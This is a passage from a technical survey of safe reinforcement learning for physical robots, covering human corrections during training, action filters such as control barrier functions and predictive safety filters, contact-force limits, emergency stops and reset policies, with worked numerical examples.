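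In a simulated task with three boxes, GAINS reached 94 percent success, 67 percent higher than HIL-SERL (apparently in percentage points). When the researchers removed the cautious choice of actions, success fell by 13.4 percent and training produced 28 more safety violations on average. Within 35 to 60 minutes, a real robot arm reached over 90 percent success at picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug.

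In the simulated comparison, people decided when to intervene, but trained expert policies supplied the corrective actions, so the comparison doesn't test how well people steer the robot. The researchers had trained the expert for the box task with GAINS, their own method, which may have favoured GAINS in the results.

Another way to handle uncertain timing is to penalise several steps before each takeover, with smaller penalties for earlier steps. *Res-HIL* by Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) does this, and stores corrections in two buffers as in HIL-SERL. With a decay factor of 0.5, the last step before a takeover might lose 1, the step before it 0.5, and the one before that 0.25. Only the first few takeovers in an episode lead to penalties, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for success. Sirius, an older imitation method, ignores a fixed number of steps before each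 takeover, so the robot doesn't copy the mistake but also learns nothing from it.

### Poor corrections

A person can also intervene at the right time but steer badly, and a robot that has to imitate every correction will copy the clumsy ones too. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the variation in people's actions to set how closely the robot imitates them. When operators hung a decorative knot on a hook, they all picked it up in much the same way, but their movements near the hook varied widely.

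Their method, SiLRI, keeps HIL-SERL's two buffers and its half-and-half minibatches. An extra network learns from the human data what a person would do in each state, on average, and how much that varies. The policy may differ from the average human action by a squared distance of up to

6 × standard deviation + 0.1

where each movement command runs from −1 to 1. A standard deviation of 0.02 gives a tolerance of 0.22, and one of 0.2 gives 1.3. If the policy exceeds the tolerance, a weight λ for that state gradually rises, and it falls again when the policy is back within it. Imitation has a share of λ/(λ + 1) in the policy's update and the critic has the rest, so with λ = 3, imitation counts for three quarters.

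On eight real tasks, SiLRI took at most half as long as HIL-SERL to reach 90 percent success. It hung the knot in all 15 test attempts, while HIL-SERL never succeeded. HIL-SERL did poorly partly because the conditions were harder than in its own paper. Objects could move up to 30 centimetres along each axis instead of less than 10, and the arm could rotate freely. With a fixed imitation weight of 0.5, the robot learned to close a bin lid just as quickly at first, but got worse when it received more poor corrections.

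Zhao and colleagues also trained robots with a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps to push a T-shaped block into place, and an unskilled one, who needed 125. SiLRI's success rate stayed at about 74 percent across the two operators, while HG-DAgger's averaged 63 percent and varied far more. These results are only suggestive because there was one training run per operator.

They found that intervening at every small mistake slowed learning, so they wrote rules for the operator:

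- Complete the task for the robot in the first three to five episodes.
- If the robot later goes badly off course, let it continue until time runs out.
- If it does so twice at the same place, take over earlier next time.
- After five failures in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

The second rule conflicts with using takeovers for safety. It is acceptable for an arm that can only move inside a fixed workspace, but a person who followed it beside the ledge would have to let the robot fall twice before helping. Designers therefore have to decide whether the supervisor's main job is to teach the robot or to protect it.

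### Five sets of experience in ReF-HIL

The most detailed division of the data comes from Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*. The person can make a brief correction, take over until the task succeeds, or mark a state as unrecoverable. The software copies the same steps into several sets, depending on what each learner needs:

| Set | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Before takeovers | Up to ten of the robot's own steps before each takeover | The critic learns to rate these actions below those of a reference policy |
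| Successes | Demonstrations, and the person's part of takeovers that end in success | Train the reference policy and set a minimum for the critic's value of its actions |
| Failures | Whole attempts that end in a state the person marked as unrecoverable | Lower the estimated values at and before such states |
| Human actions | Every step under human control, including brief corrections | Half of each minibatch; also define which actions count as close to human ones |
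| All experience | Every executed step | The other half of each minibatch |

This adds the signal about mistakes that HIL-SERL lacks. The robot learns how to finish the task from a successful takeover, but the steps that made the takeover necessary get a lower rating instead of a share of the credit.

The method also limits the search for better actions to those close to what people do. A network scores how similar an action is to human actions in the same state, and an action is close enough if it scores at least 90 percent of the reference action's score. Within this range, training favours the action with the highest critic value, with no penalty for differing from the person's action. Outside it, training moves the policy back towards the reference action. This "fence" shapes the policy during training but does not block commands to the motors.

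On five real tasks, ReF-HIL reached 90 percent success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training. Its final success rates were 91.7 to 100 percent, compared with 0 to 55 percent for SiLRI and 0 to 16.7 percent for HIL-SERL. HIL-SERL's low scores are surprising because its developers reported 100 percent success on tasks of similar difficulty. However, they trained it for one to six hours on their own equipment, so the newer comparison may mainly show how much each method learns in a short time. The error ranges come from repeated tests of the final policies, not from repeated training runs.

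When the researchers removed the reference values and the lower ratings for mistakes, success at routing a two-branched cable fell from 95 to 46.7 percent. When they instead removed the fence, which restricts the robot to roughly human actions, success on that task fell by 18.3 percentage points, but success at gear assembly rose from 95 to 100 percent. The restriction can therefore also prevent the robot from finding better actions. No experiment compared the five sets with a single labelled memory.

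### One dataset instead of several

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, store demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own steps in a single buffer, without recording who acted. For each stored state, the critic compares the recorded action with the one the current policy would take, and the policy learns to imitate whichever has the higher value. The policy therefore imitates a good correction until its own action becomes better, and it should not imitate a poor correction at all.

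The critic learns from the total reward that followed each recorded action. This gives corrections credit quickly, but ReF-HIL points out that it also gives credit to the mistakes before them. Suppose a robot makes a mistake, a person takes over, and the task succeeds 20 steps later with a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.97, the mistake gets a value of 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54. If the robot alone would have recovered only one time in ten, and just as quickly, the true value is about 0.05.

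Wang and Wang report 99 percent success on a real USB task after 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL needed about five hours to reach 100 percent. These numbers need independent confirmation because all six methods have exactly the same success rates in the real test as in a simulated peg-insertion test, an unlikely coincidence that the paper does not explain. Wang and Wang have planned but not yet run the experiments that would separate the effects of the critic and selective imitation.

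A single dataset can also carry explicit quality labels. The company Physical Intelligence did this in RECAP, the method it published in November 2025 for its π*0.6 model, a successor to the π0 model that Hi-ORS used. RECAP trains on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections together. A value network predicts how many steps remain until success, and failed attempts receive a large penalty. The software then computes the *advantage* of an action, which measures whether things went better than predicted:

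advantage = rewards over the next few steps + predicted value afterwards − predicted value before

Each step has a reward of −1. Suppose the network predicts 100 remaining steps, so the value is −100. If it predicts 80 remaining steps after the robot takes ten, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10. If it predicts 105 instead, the advantage is −15. The software labels an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold chosen for the task, and negative otherwise.

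During training, the policy receives this label as an extra input, a short text such as "Advantage: positive", and learns what both good and bad actions look like in a given situation. In operation, the software always supplies the positive label so that the policy chooses the better kind of action. Unlike a method that discards failed attempts, RECAP can use a bad step without teaching the robot to repeat it.

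Physical Intelligence applied the method to folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These results show that learning from corrections doesn't require a separate buffer. But they come from a large pretrained model that the company retrained between rounds of data collection, so they don't show which form of storage suits a small policy that updates many times a second.

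A label with only two values is crude for safety because a slow fold and a broken cup can both count as negative, although the penalty for failure does affect the value network's predictions. RECAP also labels every human correction positive, assuming that people correct well. The measurements behind SiLRI and GAINS show that this assumption is often wrong, in which case RECAP treats a clumsy correction as an example of what the robot should do.

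### Replacing the supervisor

All these methods need someone to watch the robot for most of its training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, try to automate that job with AutoSERL. The system relies on a single recorded demonstration and, unlike the backup controllers described earlier, has no analysed model of the robot's motion.

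The software moves a window along the demonstrated path as the attempt proceeds. If the gripper is more than 2 centimetres from the nearest point in the window, and that point is not behind the gripper, the software steers the gripper back to within 5 millimetres. If the gripper makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the object, the software moves it to a safe point on the path and replays the next part of the demonstration. These automatic corrections go into both the demonstration buffer and the replay buffer, as a person's corrections do in HIL-SERL.

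After 8 minutes of training, AutoSERL inserted a USB plug and a power plug in all 50 attempts each. After the same training time, SERL, HIL-SERL's predecessor, which lacks live corrections, inserted the USB plug 20 times and the power plug 0 times, although it had 20 demonstrations. On five of six tasks, AutoSERL needed no more training time than HIL-SERL to reach 100 percent success. The objects always started in the same place in these comparisons, which makes a recorded path especially useful.

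A person still has to judge whether each attempt succeeded, record a path that stays clear of obstacles, and choose the recovery points. The method also assumes that the robot holds one object and works on one target. In the tests with fixed starting positions, all automatic corrections stop permanently after the first successful attempt with fewer than ten interventions. This lets the policy improve on the demonstration, but it removes the protection while the robot is still learning.

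The idea of training a program to take over the supervisor's work is older. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch a program play Atari games and veto catastrophic actions before they took effect. The software carried out a safe action instead and recorded each decision. After a few hours of supervision, it used these records to train a "blocker", a classifier that imitated the person's vetoes and then replaced the person.

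The blocker prevented every catastrophe in the games where catastrophes were easy to recognise. In *Road Runner*, where they were more complex, it only reduced their number, because the learner found situations that the blocker misjudged. Saunders and colleagues estimated the human labour as

time to judge one action × actions per catastrophic one × catastrophic examples needed

and concluded that the method would take an infeasible amount of labour in more demanding environments. Suppose a person needs one second per action, one action in 2,000 is dangerous, and the blocker needs 100 dangerous examples. The person then has to judge 200,000 actions, which takes about 56 hours. If the robot becomes ten times safer before the blocker has enough examples, the remaining ones take ten times as long to collect. A veto also has to arrive before the motors act. The ledge robot sends a command every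 0.05 seconds, so it would have to slow down twentyfold to wait for the person's decision.

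## Checking each action before the robot carries it out

An action filter is software that checks each command from the policy against a safety condition before it reaches the motors, and replaces unsafe commands with safer ones. Unlike a takeover, which usually lasts many steps, a filter can change a single command slightly and leave the policy in control. A filter with a correct model of the robot limits harm from the first step, even while the replay buffers are empty. If the filter relies on a learned safety critic, its reliability is limited by the data used to train the critic.

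### Rejecting actions that a critic rates too risky

SQRL, the method of Srinivasan and colleagues, uses the safety critic as the filter. It sets the probability of every action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold to zero and scales up the rest to sum to 1. Suppose that at the edge, the robot's policy would step forward with probability 0.7, turn left with 0.2 and turn right with 0.1, and the critic estimates the risks at 0.9, 0.02 and 0.03. A threshold of 0.05 rules out stepping forward, so the robot turns left two times out of three.

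Since motor commands vary continuously, the software draws candidate commands from the policy and discards the risky ones. If no candidate passes, it picks the least risky. In the simulated tests, these fallback commands typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn for the rest of the episode.

The filter works without a model of the robot, but the critic must go through a practice phase first. A simulated four-legged robot first practised running at 0.3 metres a second, then learned to run at 0.4 metres a second with the filter on. It fell about 5 percent of the time while learning, and a robot learning without the filter fell about three times as often.

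Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy during this later training keeps the risk below the chosen level. The proof assumes that the critic's estimates are exactly right, that the practice data cover every state and action the robot meets later, and that a safe action always exists. The proof depends most on the first assumption, which no trained critic meets.

### Control barrier functions

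A control barrier function replaces the learned estimate with a formula. Designers choose a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its border. The filter needs the current state, the proposed command and a model of how commands change h. Among all the commands that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

it passes on the one closest to the proposal. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed this approach with cars in mind, and *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) still uses the same filter with a constant α.

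For the ledge robot, let h be its distance d from the edge in metres, and let the command v be its speed towards the edge. The distance then falls at the rate v, and the condition becomes

v ≤ α × d

Suppose α is 0.8 per second and the policy outputs a speed of 0.5 metres a second toward the edge. At a distance of 1 metre, the limit is 0.8 metres a second, so the command passes unchanged. At 0.25 metres, the filter lowers the speed to the limit of 0.2 metres a second. Even if the policy's command is always above the limit, the filter slows the robot in proportion to the distance left. A robot that starts 1 metre away is still 1.8 centimetres from the edge after five seconds, and in theory it never reaches the edge.

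A larger α lets the robot approach the edge faster but forces it to brake harder. With α = 4, the speed limit half a metre from the edge is 2 metres per second, and following the limit from there requires a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared. The car in the earlier braking example can manage only 4.9 on the floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5. The simple condition assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. If it can't, designers have to include the speed in h, for example by subtracting the stopping distance from d.

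Some dangers have no obvious formula. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, a robot arm has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them, and people can only label camera images as spilled or not spilled. An ordinary classifier trained on these labels gives a function that is nearly flat until it jumps at the moment of failure, so it barely distinguishes slightly risky commands from safe ones until failure can no longer be avoided. The researchers add a training penalty that makes the function change gradually. Their filter then scores 7,600 candidate commands in about 10 milliseconds and picks the permitted one closest to the proposed command. They state that they can't give a formal guarantee because parts of the system are learned. The filter of Ju and colleagues is also a learned barrier of this type.

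### Keeping a safe plan available

A predictive filter checks whether the robot could still reach safety after the proposed command. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed one that works with any reinforcement learning method. In a typical version, the software repeats these steps:

1. Read the current state and the policy's proposed command.
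2. Search for a plan, perhaps 20 commands long, whose first command is as close as possible to the proposal.
3. Accept only plans that keep the robot within its limits for every disturbance up to an assumed size, and that end where a known controller can keep it safe indefinitely, for example standing still.
4. Carry out the first command of the plan and start again.

If the model is right, the search for a backup plan can't fail at the next step, because the rest of the old plan followed by the known controller is still a valid plan. Simplex systems also rely on a trusted controller, but here the software recalculates the backup plan at every step.

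Suppose the ledge robot moves at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 centimetres to stop. Each step at this speed moves it 5 centimetres. At 40 centimetres from the edge, the filter allows another step because 35 centimetres would remain. At 28 centimetres, another step would leave only 23, so the filter makes the robot brake immediately, and it stops 3 centimetres from the edge.

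In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight with and without such a filter. Without the filter, 82.8 percent of training steps broke a limit on position, speed or tilt, and a penalty for violations reduced this only to 67.0 percent. These rates were high partly because the target path extended slightly beyond the permitted area. With the filter and safe starting positions, the rate was 0.22 percent. Each training step took about five times as long with the filter, but the policy needed far fewer steps.

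The same researchers then flew policies trained in a second simulation on a real Crazyflie drone, with the filter on. A policy trained with the filter scored up to 20 percent higher than one trained without it, but only about 1.5 percent higher if the other policy had trained with a penalty for violations. They report violations during the simulated training but give no count for the real flights.

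Filters that use a precomputed safe set usually intervene only at its border, which can make the robot jerk. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) turn such a set into a barrier with a single setting that determines how strongly the filter intervenes before the border. They also train a faster approximation of the filter, but their guarantee covers only the exact calculation.

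### Allowing only safe directions

ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold) changes what the policy's output means so that no output corresponds to an unsafe command. Liu, Zhang and colleagues extended it to wheeled robots and to workspaces with moving people in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022).

The software adds a *slack variable* μ to each constraint, which measures the room left before the limit. For the ledge robot, μ equals d. It then works out which combinations of motor command and change in μ keep this equation true, and the policy's output selects one of them. With a simple choice of slack, an output a between −1 and 1 becomes the speed

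v = a × d

in metres a second. This gives the same limit as the barrier with α = 1, but ATACOM scales every command, while the barrier filter changes only those above the limit. An output of 0.5 means 0.5 metres a second at a distance of 1 metre and 0.125 at 0.25 metres. The scaling also slows down a retreat from the edge. Liu and colleagues therefore designed a slack variable that leaves commands almost unchanged until the robot is close to a limit.

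The filter needs constraints that change smoothly, a model of the robot's motion, and the speeds of any moving obstacles. To keep a robot's arms away from people, Liu and colleagues used a neural network that estimates the distance to a human body in any posture. They trained policies in simulation, and a TIAGo++ robot then handed over a cup of water while a person reached across the workspace.

### Tests on physical robots

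*Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) describes how Google had a legged robot learn gaits directly on hardware. The team defined a "safety trigger set" of states in which the robot was about to fall but could still recover. When the learner's actions led to one of these states, a recovery policy took over. An approximate model then predicted where the robot would go next, and the learner regained control only if all the predicted states were safe.

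The robot learned an energy-saving walk and a narrow "catwalk" gait without falling. It fell four times while learning to balance on two legs, even though the team had pretrained the balancing policy in simulation. During the energy-saving walk, the recovery policy's share of activity dropped from 20 percent to nearly zero, which suggests that the learner itself became safe. During two-legged balancing, the share dropped only from 82.5 to 67.5 percent. The team had to adjust the trigger set on the real robot before learning began. The published account does not include a fall count without the recovery policy.

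In *SafeMimic*, Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025) compared a robot's exploration with and without a filter that checks its actions. The Tiago++ robot watched one video of a person doing a household task, such as putting food in an oven, and then adapted the movements by trial and error. Six kinds of failure counted as unsafe, including collisions, excessive force and dropped objects. Separate critics, trained in simulation, predicted the different kinds of failure, and the filter used the highest of their estimates. Across seven tasks with five attempts each, a human observer judged 14.2 percent of the robot's actions unsafe without the critics and 0.6 percent with them.

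The same study compares filtering with training only on safe data. A policy that imitated all the safe actions from the simulator still took unsafe actions 10.8 percent of the time, and one that imitated only successful episodes took them 9.5 percent of the time. These policies ran only on placing, opening and closing, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, checking each action prevented far more unsafe actions than restricting the training data. The critics also raised false alarms, and on some parts of the tasks a robot that copied the person's movements did better without them.

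The test with the bag of sweets had 20 trials from each of three starting arrangements:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches fully to a safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Learned barrier, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Learned barrier, gradual function | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented spills, but only the gradual barrier guided the arm to a safe way of lifting the bag. The researchers had chosen some arrangements because they provoked unsafe behaviour, so 62 percent is not a normal spill rate. No spills in 60 trials is consistent with a true spill rate of up to 5 percent. The policy did not learn during these trials.

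ATACOM has worked during long training on a real robot. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Liu describes an air hockey robot whose policy scored in 86 percent of attempts in simulation but only 12 percent on the real table. After 3,000 real episodes, or about 24 hours, it scored in 71 percent. ATACOM enforced 21 constraints that kept the mallet on the table, the elbow and wrist clear of it, and the joints within their limits. Liu doesn't report how often the robot violated these constraints, so the result is better evidence that a filtered robot can learn than that it stays safe. *SAFTER* (2026) takes its filter into account when training the policy, and reports efficient learning and good real-world performance in changed surroundings.

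### Where filters fail

A filter with a wrong model can approve a dangerous command. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured prediction errors as large as 0.127 on the real drone, but they set the filter's error bound to 0.052 because there were many outliers. The drone's real errors could therefore exceed the bound the guarantee assumes.

Even a steady disturbance can push the robot out of the safe set. Suppose wind pushes the ledge robot towards the edge at 8 centimetres a second, and the filter doesn't account for it. With α = 0.8, the filter would not command a retreat fast enough to offset the wind until the robot was 10 centimetres past the edge. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed robot stays within an enlarged version of the safe set. Designers who know the wind will never push harder than this can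 therefore set the filter's border 10 centimetres before the real edge.

Filters also miss dangers that nobody included. The air hockey constraints describe the table and the robot's joints, so they don't protect a person who leans over the table. Even a perfect barrier for a ledge doesn't help if the robot's sensors can't detect the ledge. Learned filters also miss new types of failure, since Bahety and colleagues had to list the types in advance.

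Delay makes the filter react to where the robot was a moment ago. Suppose the distance readings are 150 milliseconds old, which is how long the rescue calculation took on the cheap computer in the Real-DRL tests. A robot that starts half a metre from the ledge and always drives as fast as the barrier allows with α = 4 ends up about 6 centimetres past the edge. With α = 0.8, the same delay doesn't take it past the edge.

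Sometimes no permitted action exists. A car that is 30 centimetres from the edge and needs 41 centimetres to stop will go over whatever the filter does. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study such conflicts between safety conditions and motor limits. For robots described by a linear model, they calculate the region in which a permitted command exists. They also identify conflicts that no choice of α can remove.

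Designers must decide what the filter does in such a case. The learned barrier switches to a safety policy. Bahety and colleagues make the robot reverse its last action, which works for a half-open drawer but not for a dropped glass. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let the plan break a limit slightly, with a penalty, and they attribute the remaining 0.22 percent of violations to this. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that small deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second planning problem that always has a solution and leads the robot back towards the safe region, but they tested it only on numerical examples.

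A filter can also keep the robot safe but prevent it from reaching its goal. If the goal lies directly behind a pit, the policy commands the robot forward and the filter blocks the movement, so the robot may stand at the border indefinitely. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points and endless loops.

### Guarantees from a model and estimates from data

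| Filter | Takes in | Computes | Passes on | Must be known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL | State and candidate actions | Estimated risk of each action | An action below the threshold, or the least risky one | Examples of failures |
| Barrier function | State and proposed command | How fast the safety margin would shrink | The closest permitted command | A valid barrier and a model of motion |
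| Predictive filter | State and proposed command | A plan that ends safely | The plan's first command | A model, a bound on its errors, and a controller for the final states |
| ATACOM | State and policy output | Directions that respect the constraints | A command in one of those directions | The constraints and a model of motion |

The guarantees of the last three filters hold only if the model and its error bounds are right. Designers can test these assumptions largely without accidents by comparing the model's prediction with the result at every ordinary step. This comparison revealed the drone's outliers. However, errors measured on safe ground may be smaller than those near the ledge.

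A critic needs no model and can recognise dangers that are hard to express as a formula, such as a lost grasp. But designers can measure how many dangers it misses only by testing it on failures, and the risk of an unsafe action grows with the length of the task. If 0.6 percent of the filtered actions are unsafe and the errors are independent, a task with 100 actions has a 45 percent chance of including at least one unsafe action. According to Liu, a robot with known constraints and a known model can stay safe throughout training, whereas a critic without a model mainly helps the robot learn a policy that is safe by the end.

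A robot could use a barrier to enforce its joint limits and its distance from the ledge, and a critic to evaluate its grip on a glass. But each added condition makes it more likely that no command will satisfy them all.

### How a strict filter affects the critic behind it

A good filter prevents the events a critic learns from. Suppose 100 of the 20,000 steps a policy proposes would take the robot off the ledge, and a critic-based filter blocks 95 of them. The robot records five falls instead of 100. If training samples all steps equally in minibatches of 32, about one minibatch in 125 contains a fall, instead of one in seven. The five falls are especially informative because each shows a step that the critic wrongly approved. The robot has no record of what would have happened after the 95 blocked steps, just as it has none for actions that a takeover prevents.

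If the critic keeps training on such data, it can forget the danger, much as Lipton's unfiltered learners did, until the filter again allows the robot to step off the ledge. Ju and colleagues keep a separate buffer of unsafe transitions partly to prevent this.

The closest experimental evidence comes from the arm with the bag of sweets. In a separate test, the arm repeatedly attempted an unsafe diagonal lift, and the filter had to correct it. With a critic trained only on data from a cautious safety policy, the arm moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20 percent of trials. With a critic trained half on that data and half on data from a task policy, it moved more smoothly and spilled less often. The researchers apparently ran only ten trials per method, so 20 percent could mean two spills. They also varied which policy supplied the data, not how strict the filter was. The experiment shows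 that a critic can be inaccurate for actions missing from its data, but not how quickly a filter would cause that inaccuracy in operation.

Srinivasan and colleagues counter the shortage of risky examples during the practice phase by choosing actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold. This produces data near the threshold, where actions are hardest for the critic to classify. A physical robot trained this way would also spend much of its time close to failure. The second sweets critic got its risky examples from movements simulated in a learned world model, so collecting them caused no real spills.

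A task policy can come to depend on its filter, as it can on a recovery policy. In the drone simulation, a policy trained with the filter and a small penalty for corrections scored 214 out of 250 with the filter on and 31 with it off. A policy trained with a penalty ten times as large scored about 211 either way, but it still broke the limits without the filter.

Barrier functions with a fixed formula don't lose accuracy as accidents become rarer, because they don't use a critic. Critics that stay fixed after training, like those in the household tasks, don't forget either. But a critic that keeps learning while the filter is running gets fewer new examples of failure as the filter improves, so it depends more on a buffer of old ones.

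## Force limits, workspaces, resets and legal rules

If the policy, the recovery policy and the action filter all fail, the damage depends on what the robot hits and how hard. Force limits, padding and fences reduce the damage but don't prevent the failure. The robot still records the fall or collision, so its safety critic can learn from an event that a working filter would have prevented.

### Capping the contact force

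An arm that learns to insert a connector has to touch things, and at first it will often push in the wrong place. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, the predecessor of HIL-SERL, describe a controller that makes such mistakes less harmful. In their example, the policy sends a target position 10 times a second. A faster controller works out the motor commands 1,000 times a second and pulls the gripper towards the target like a damped spring:

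force = stiffness × position error + damping × rate of change of the error + two correction terms

The position error is the distance between the gripper and its target. Suppose the policy commands a point 5 centimetres below a table top. The gripper stops at the surface, but the error remains. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the arm keeps pressing with 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kilograms. SERL's controller clips the error to a maximum Δ before it calculates the force. The table of illustrative numbers compares clipping with using a softer spring.

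| Controller | Stiffness | Largest error used | Steady force on the table | Gripper's distance from target if friction is 2 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2,000 N/m | 50 mm | 100 N | 1 mm |
| Softer spring | 200 N/m | 50 mm | 10 N | 10 mm |
| Clipped error | 2,000 N/m | 5 mm | 10 N | 1 mm |

The softer spring limits the force as well as clipping does, but a little friction leaves the gripper a centimetre from its target, which is too far to insert a connector. Clipping avoids this loss of accuracy.

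Designers could instead limit the size of the policy's commands. With a limit of 5 millimetres, the arm would need 60 commands, or six seconds, to cross 30 centimetres. Luo and colleagues note that a circuit board may tolerate errors of only micrometres. At 50 micrometres per command, the same movement would take ten minutes. The fast controller avoids this delay because it measures the error from the gripper's current position. In free space, the clipped target moves ahead with the gripper, so the gripper can travel up to 50 centimetres between two policy commands, in 100 control steps of up to 5 millimetres each. Luo and colleagues also considered a force sensor, which can be noisy and hard to calibrate.

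The formal bound on the force from the spring and the damper is

stiffness × Δ + 2 × damping × Δ × control frequency

The second term covers an error that swings from one extreme to the other within a single control step. With a damping of 20 newton-seconds per metre, this term is 200 newtons, so the guaranteed limit in the example is 210 newtons, not 10. In steady contact, the error hardly changes and the force stays near 10 newtons. The software also smooths the policy's targets, which makes sudden swings less likely. Logs from a Franka arm show the controller clipping the target at a table and allowing fast movement in free space, but they contain only positions, not contact forces.

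The bound covers only the force the controller commands at the gripper. A fast-moving arm also hits with the momentum of its own mass, and its elbow can hit something the gripper never touches. Even a force within the bound can do damage, since ten newtons through the tip of a screwdriver can ruin a circuit board.

For the learner, clipping is part of how the arm responds. The clipping rule stays the same throughout training, so it doesn't make old records outdated, whereas a changing safety critic in Recovery RL can.

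### Speed, torque, padding and tethers

A robot's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. A 12-kilogram robot has 1.5 joules at half a metre per second and 6 joules at 1 metre per second, so halving the speed limit cuts collision energy by three quarters. A lower limit makes little difference at the ledge, because a one-metre drop adds about 118 joules at any walking speed.

A torque limit restricts how hard a joint can turn. The resulting force is the torque divided by the distance from the joint. A limit of 20 newton-metres therefore allows 40 newtons half a metre from the joint, but 200 newtons at 10 centimetres, where the arm might trap someone's finger. A low limit can also cause falls, since a legged robot needs high torque to catch itself after a stumble.

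Padding gives the robot more distance in which to stop. Averaged over the impact,

force = weight × (drop + stopping distance) / stopping distance

Suppose the robot's body drops 30 centimetres as it topples. On a hard floor that gives way by 2 millimetres, the average force is 151 times the robot's weight. On foam that compresses by 3 centimetres, it is 11 times the weight. In a fall from a one-metre ledge onto the same foam, the average force would be 34 times the weight, even if the foam didn't bottom out.

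The formula also applies to a tether attached to a frame above the robot. If the rope has 20 centimetres of slack and stretches by 3 centimetres as it catches the robot, the force is nearly 8 times the robot's weight. With 2 centimetres of slack and the same stretch, it is less than twice the robot's weight. But a tight tether can hold up a robot that would otherwise have fallen, and the replay buffer then records a bad step as harmless. To avoid this, designers can measure the tension in the rope and count a strong pull as a violation.

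### Fences and emergency stops

A fence or a closed cell keeps people out of the robot's reach, whatever the policy does. Designers can also define the workspace in software, as a box that the gripper's target may not leave. A software limit costs less and is easier to change, but it fails if the position measurements are wrong.

An emergency stop depends on someone noticing the danger in time. If the ledge robot moves at 1 metre a second, it travels 50 centimetres before a person with a half-second reaction time presses the button. Braking takes another 25 centimetres, so the danger has to be visible while the robot is at least 75 centimetres from the edge. Cutting the power isn't always safe. A stationary arm with brakes on its joints will hold its position, but a two-legged robot will collapse.

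The software also has to record emergency stops correctly. Suppose the robot receives −1 for every step until it completes the task, as in Recovery RL's block tasks. With a discount factor of 0.9, continuing forever without success is worth −10. If the software stores an emergency stop as an ordinary end of the episode, the action before it gets a value of only −1, so the robot learns to provoke emergency stops. Penalizing the stop removes this incentive if the penalty is larger than any loss the robot could avoid by ending the episode early.

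### Why resets take so much time

After a fall, someone usually has to pick up the robot and put it back. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, point out that data collection stops while the robot waits to be reset. A run of 20,000 steps at 20 steps a second takes about 17 minutes. If the robot falls ten times and each reset takes two minutes, the resets add 20 minutes, which is longer than the training itself.

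The method trains a forward policy to do the task and a reset policy to return the robot to its starting conditions. Both policies can learn from the same experience because the method is off-policy. Each step gets two rewards, one for progress on the task and one for closeness to a starting state, such as standing upright.

The reset policy's critic also decides when to abandon an attempt:

1. The forward policy proposes an action.
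2. The critic estimates how well the reset policy could get back after that action.
3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the robot doesn't carry out the action, and the reset policy takes over. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an *early abort*.
4. Otherwise the robot carries out the action, and the forward policy continues until its time is up. The reset policy then brings the robot back.
5. If the reset policy fails N times in a row, a person resets the robot by hand.

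If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the critic's estimate is roughly the probability of getting back. If the threshold is 0.4 and the critic estimates a 0.3 chance of a successful return after a step towards the ledge, the robot turns back without taking the step. A low estimate may only mean that the reset policy is still unskilled, so the robot stays close to its starting point at first and goes further as the policy improves.

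The software trains several critics to allow for uncertainty. Suppose three critics estimate 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the threshold is 0.4. A pessimistic rule aborts because one estimate is below the threshold. A rule based on the average, 0.47, continues. So does an optimistic rule, which aborts only if all three estimates are below the threshold. Eysenbach and colleagues expected the pessimistic rule to reduce manual resets, though it might also reduce exploration.

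In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 percent without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. A simulated robot arm pushing a puck that could leave the workspace learned somewhat more slowly than with ordinary training, but eventually earned the same reward with half as many manual resets. A simulated robot running near a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as with ordinary training and finished with a substantially higher reward, probably because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

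Resetting also helped in a task where a robot had to catch a ball in a cup and nothing could go permanently wrong. Without resets, the robot kept the ball in the cup after the first catch, since that earned the maximum reward, and never learned to catch reliably. A reset policy made it drop the ball and practise again.

### States that the robot cannot undo

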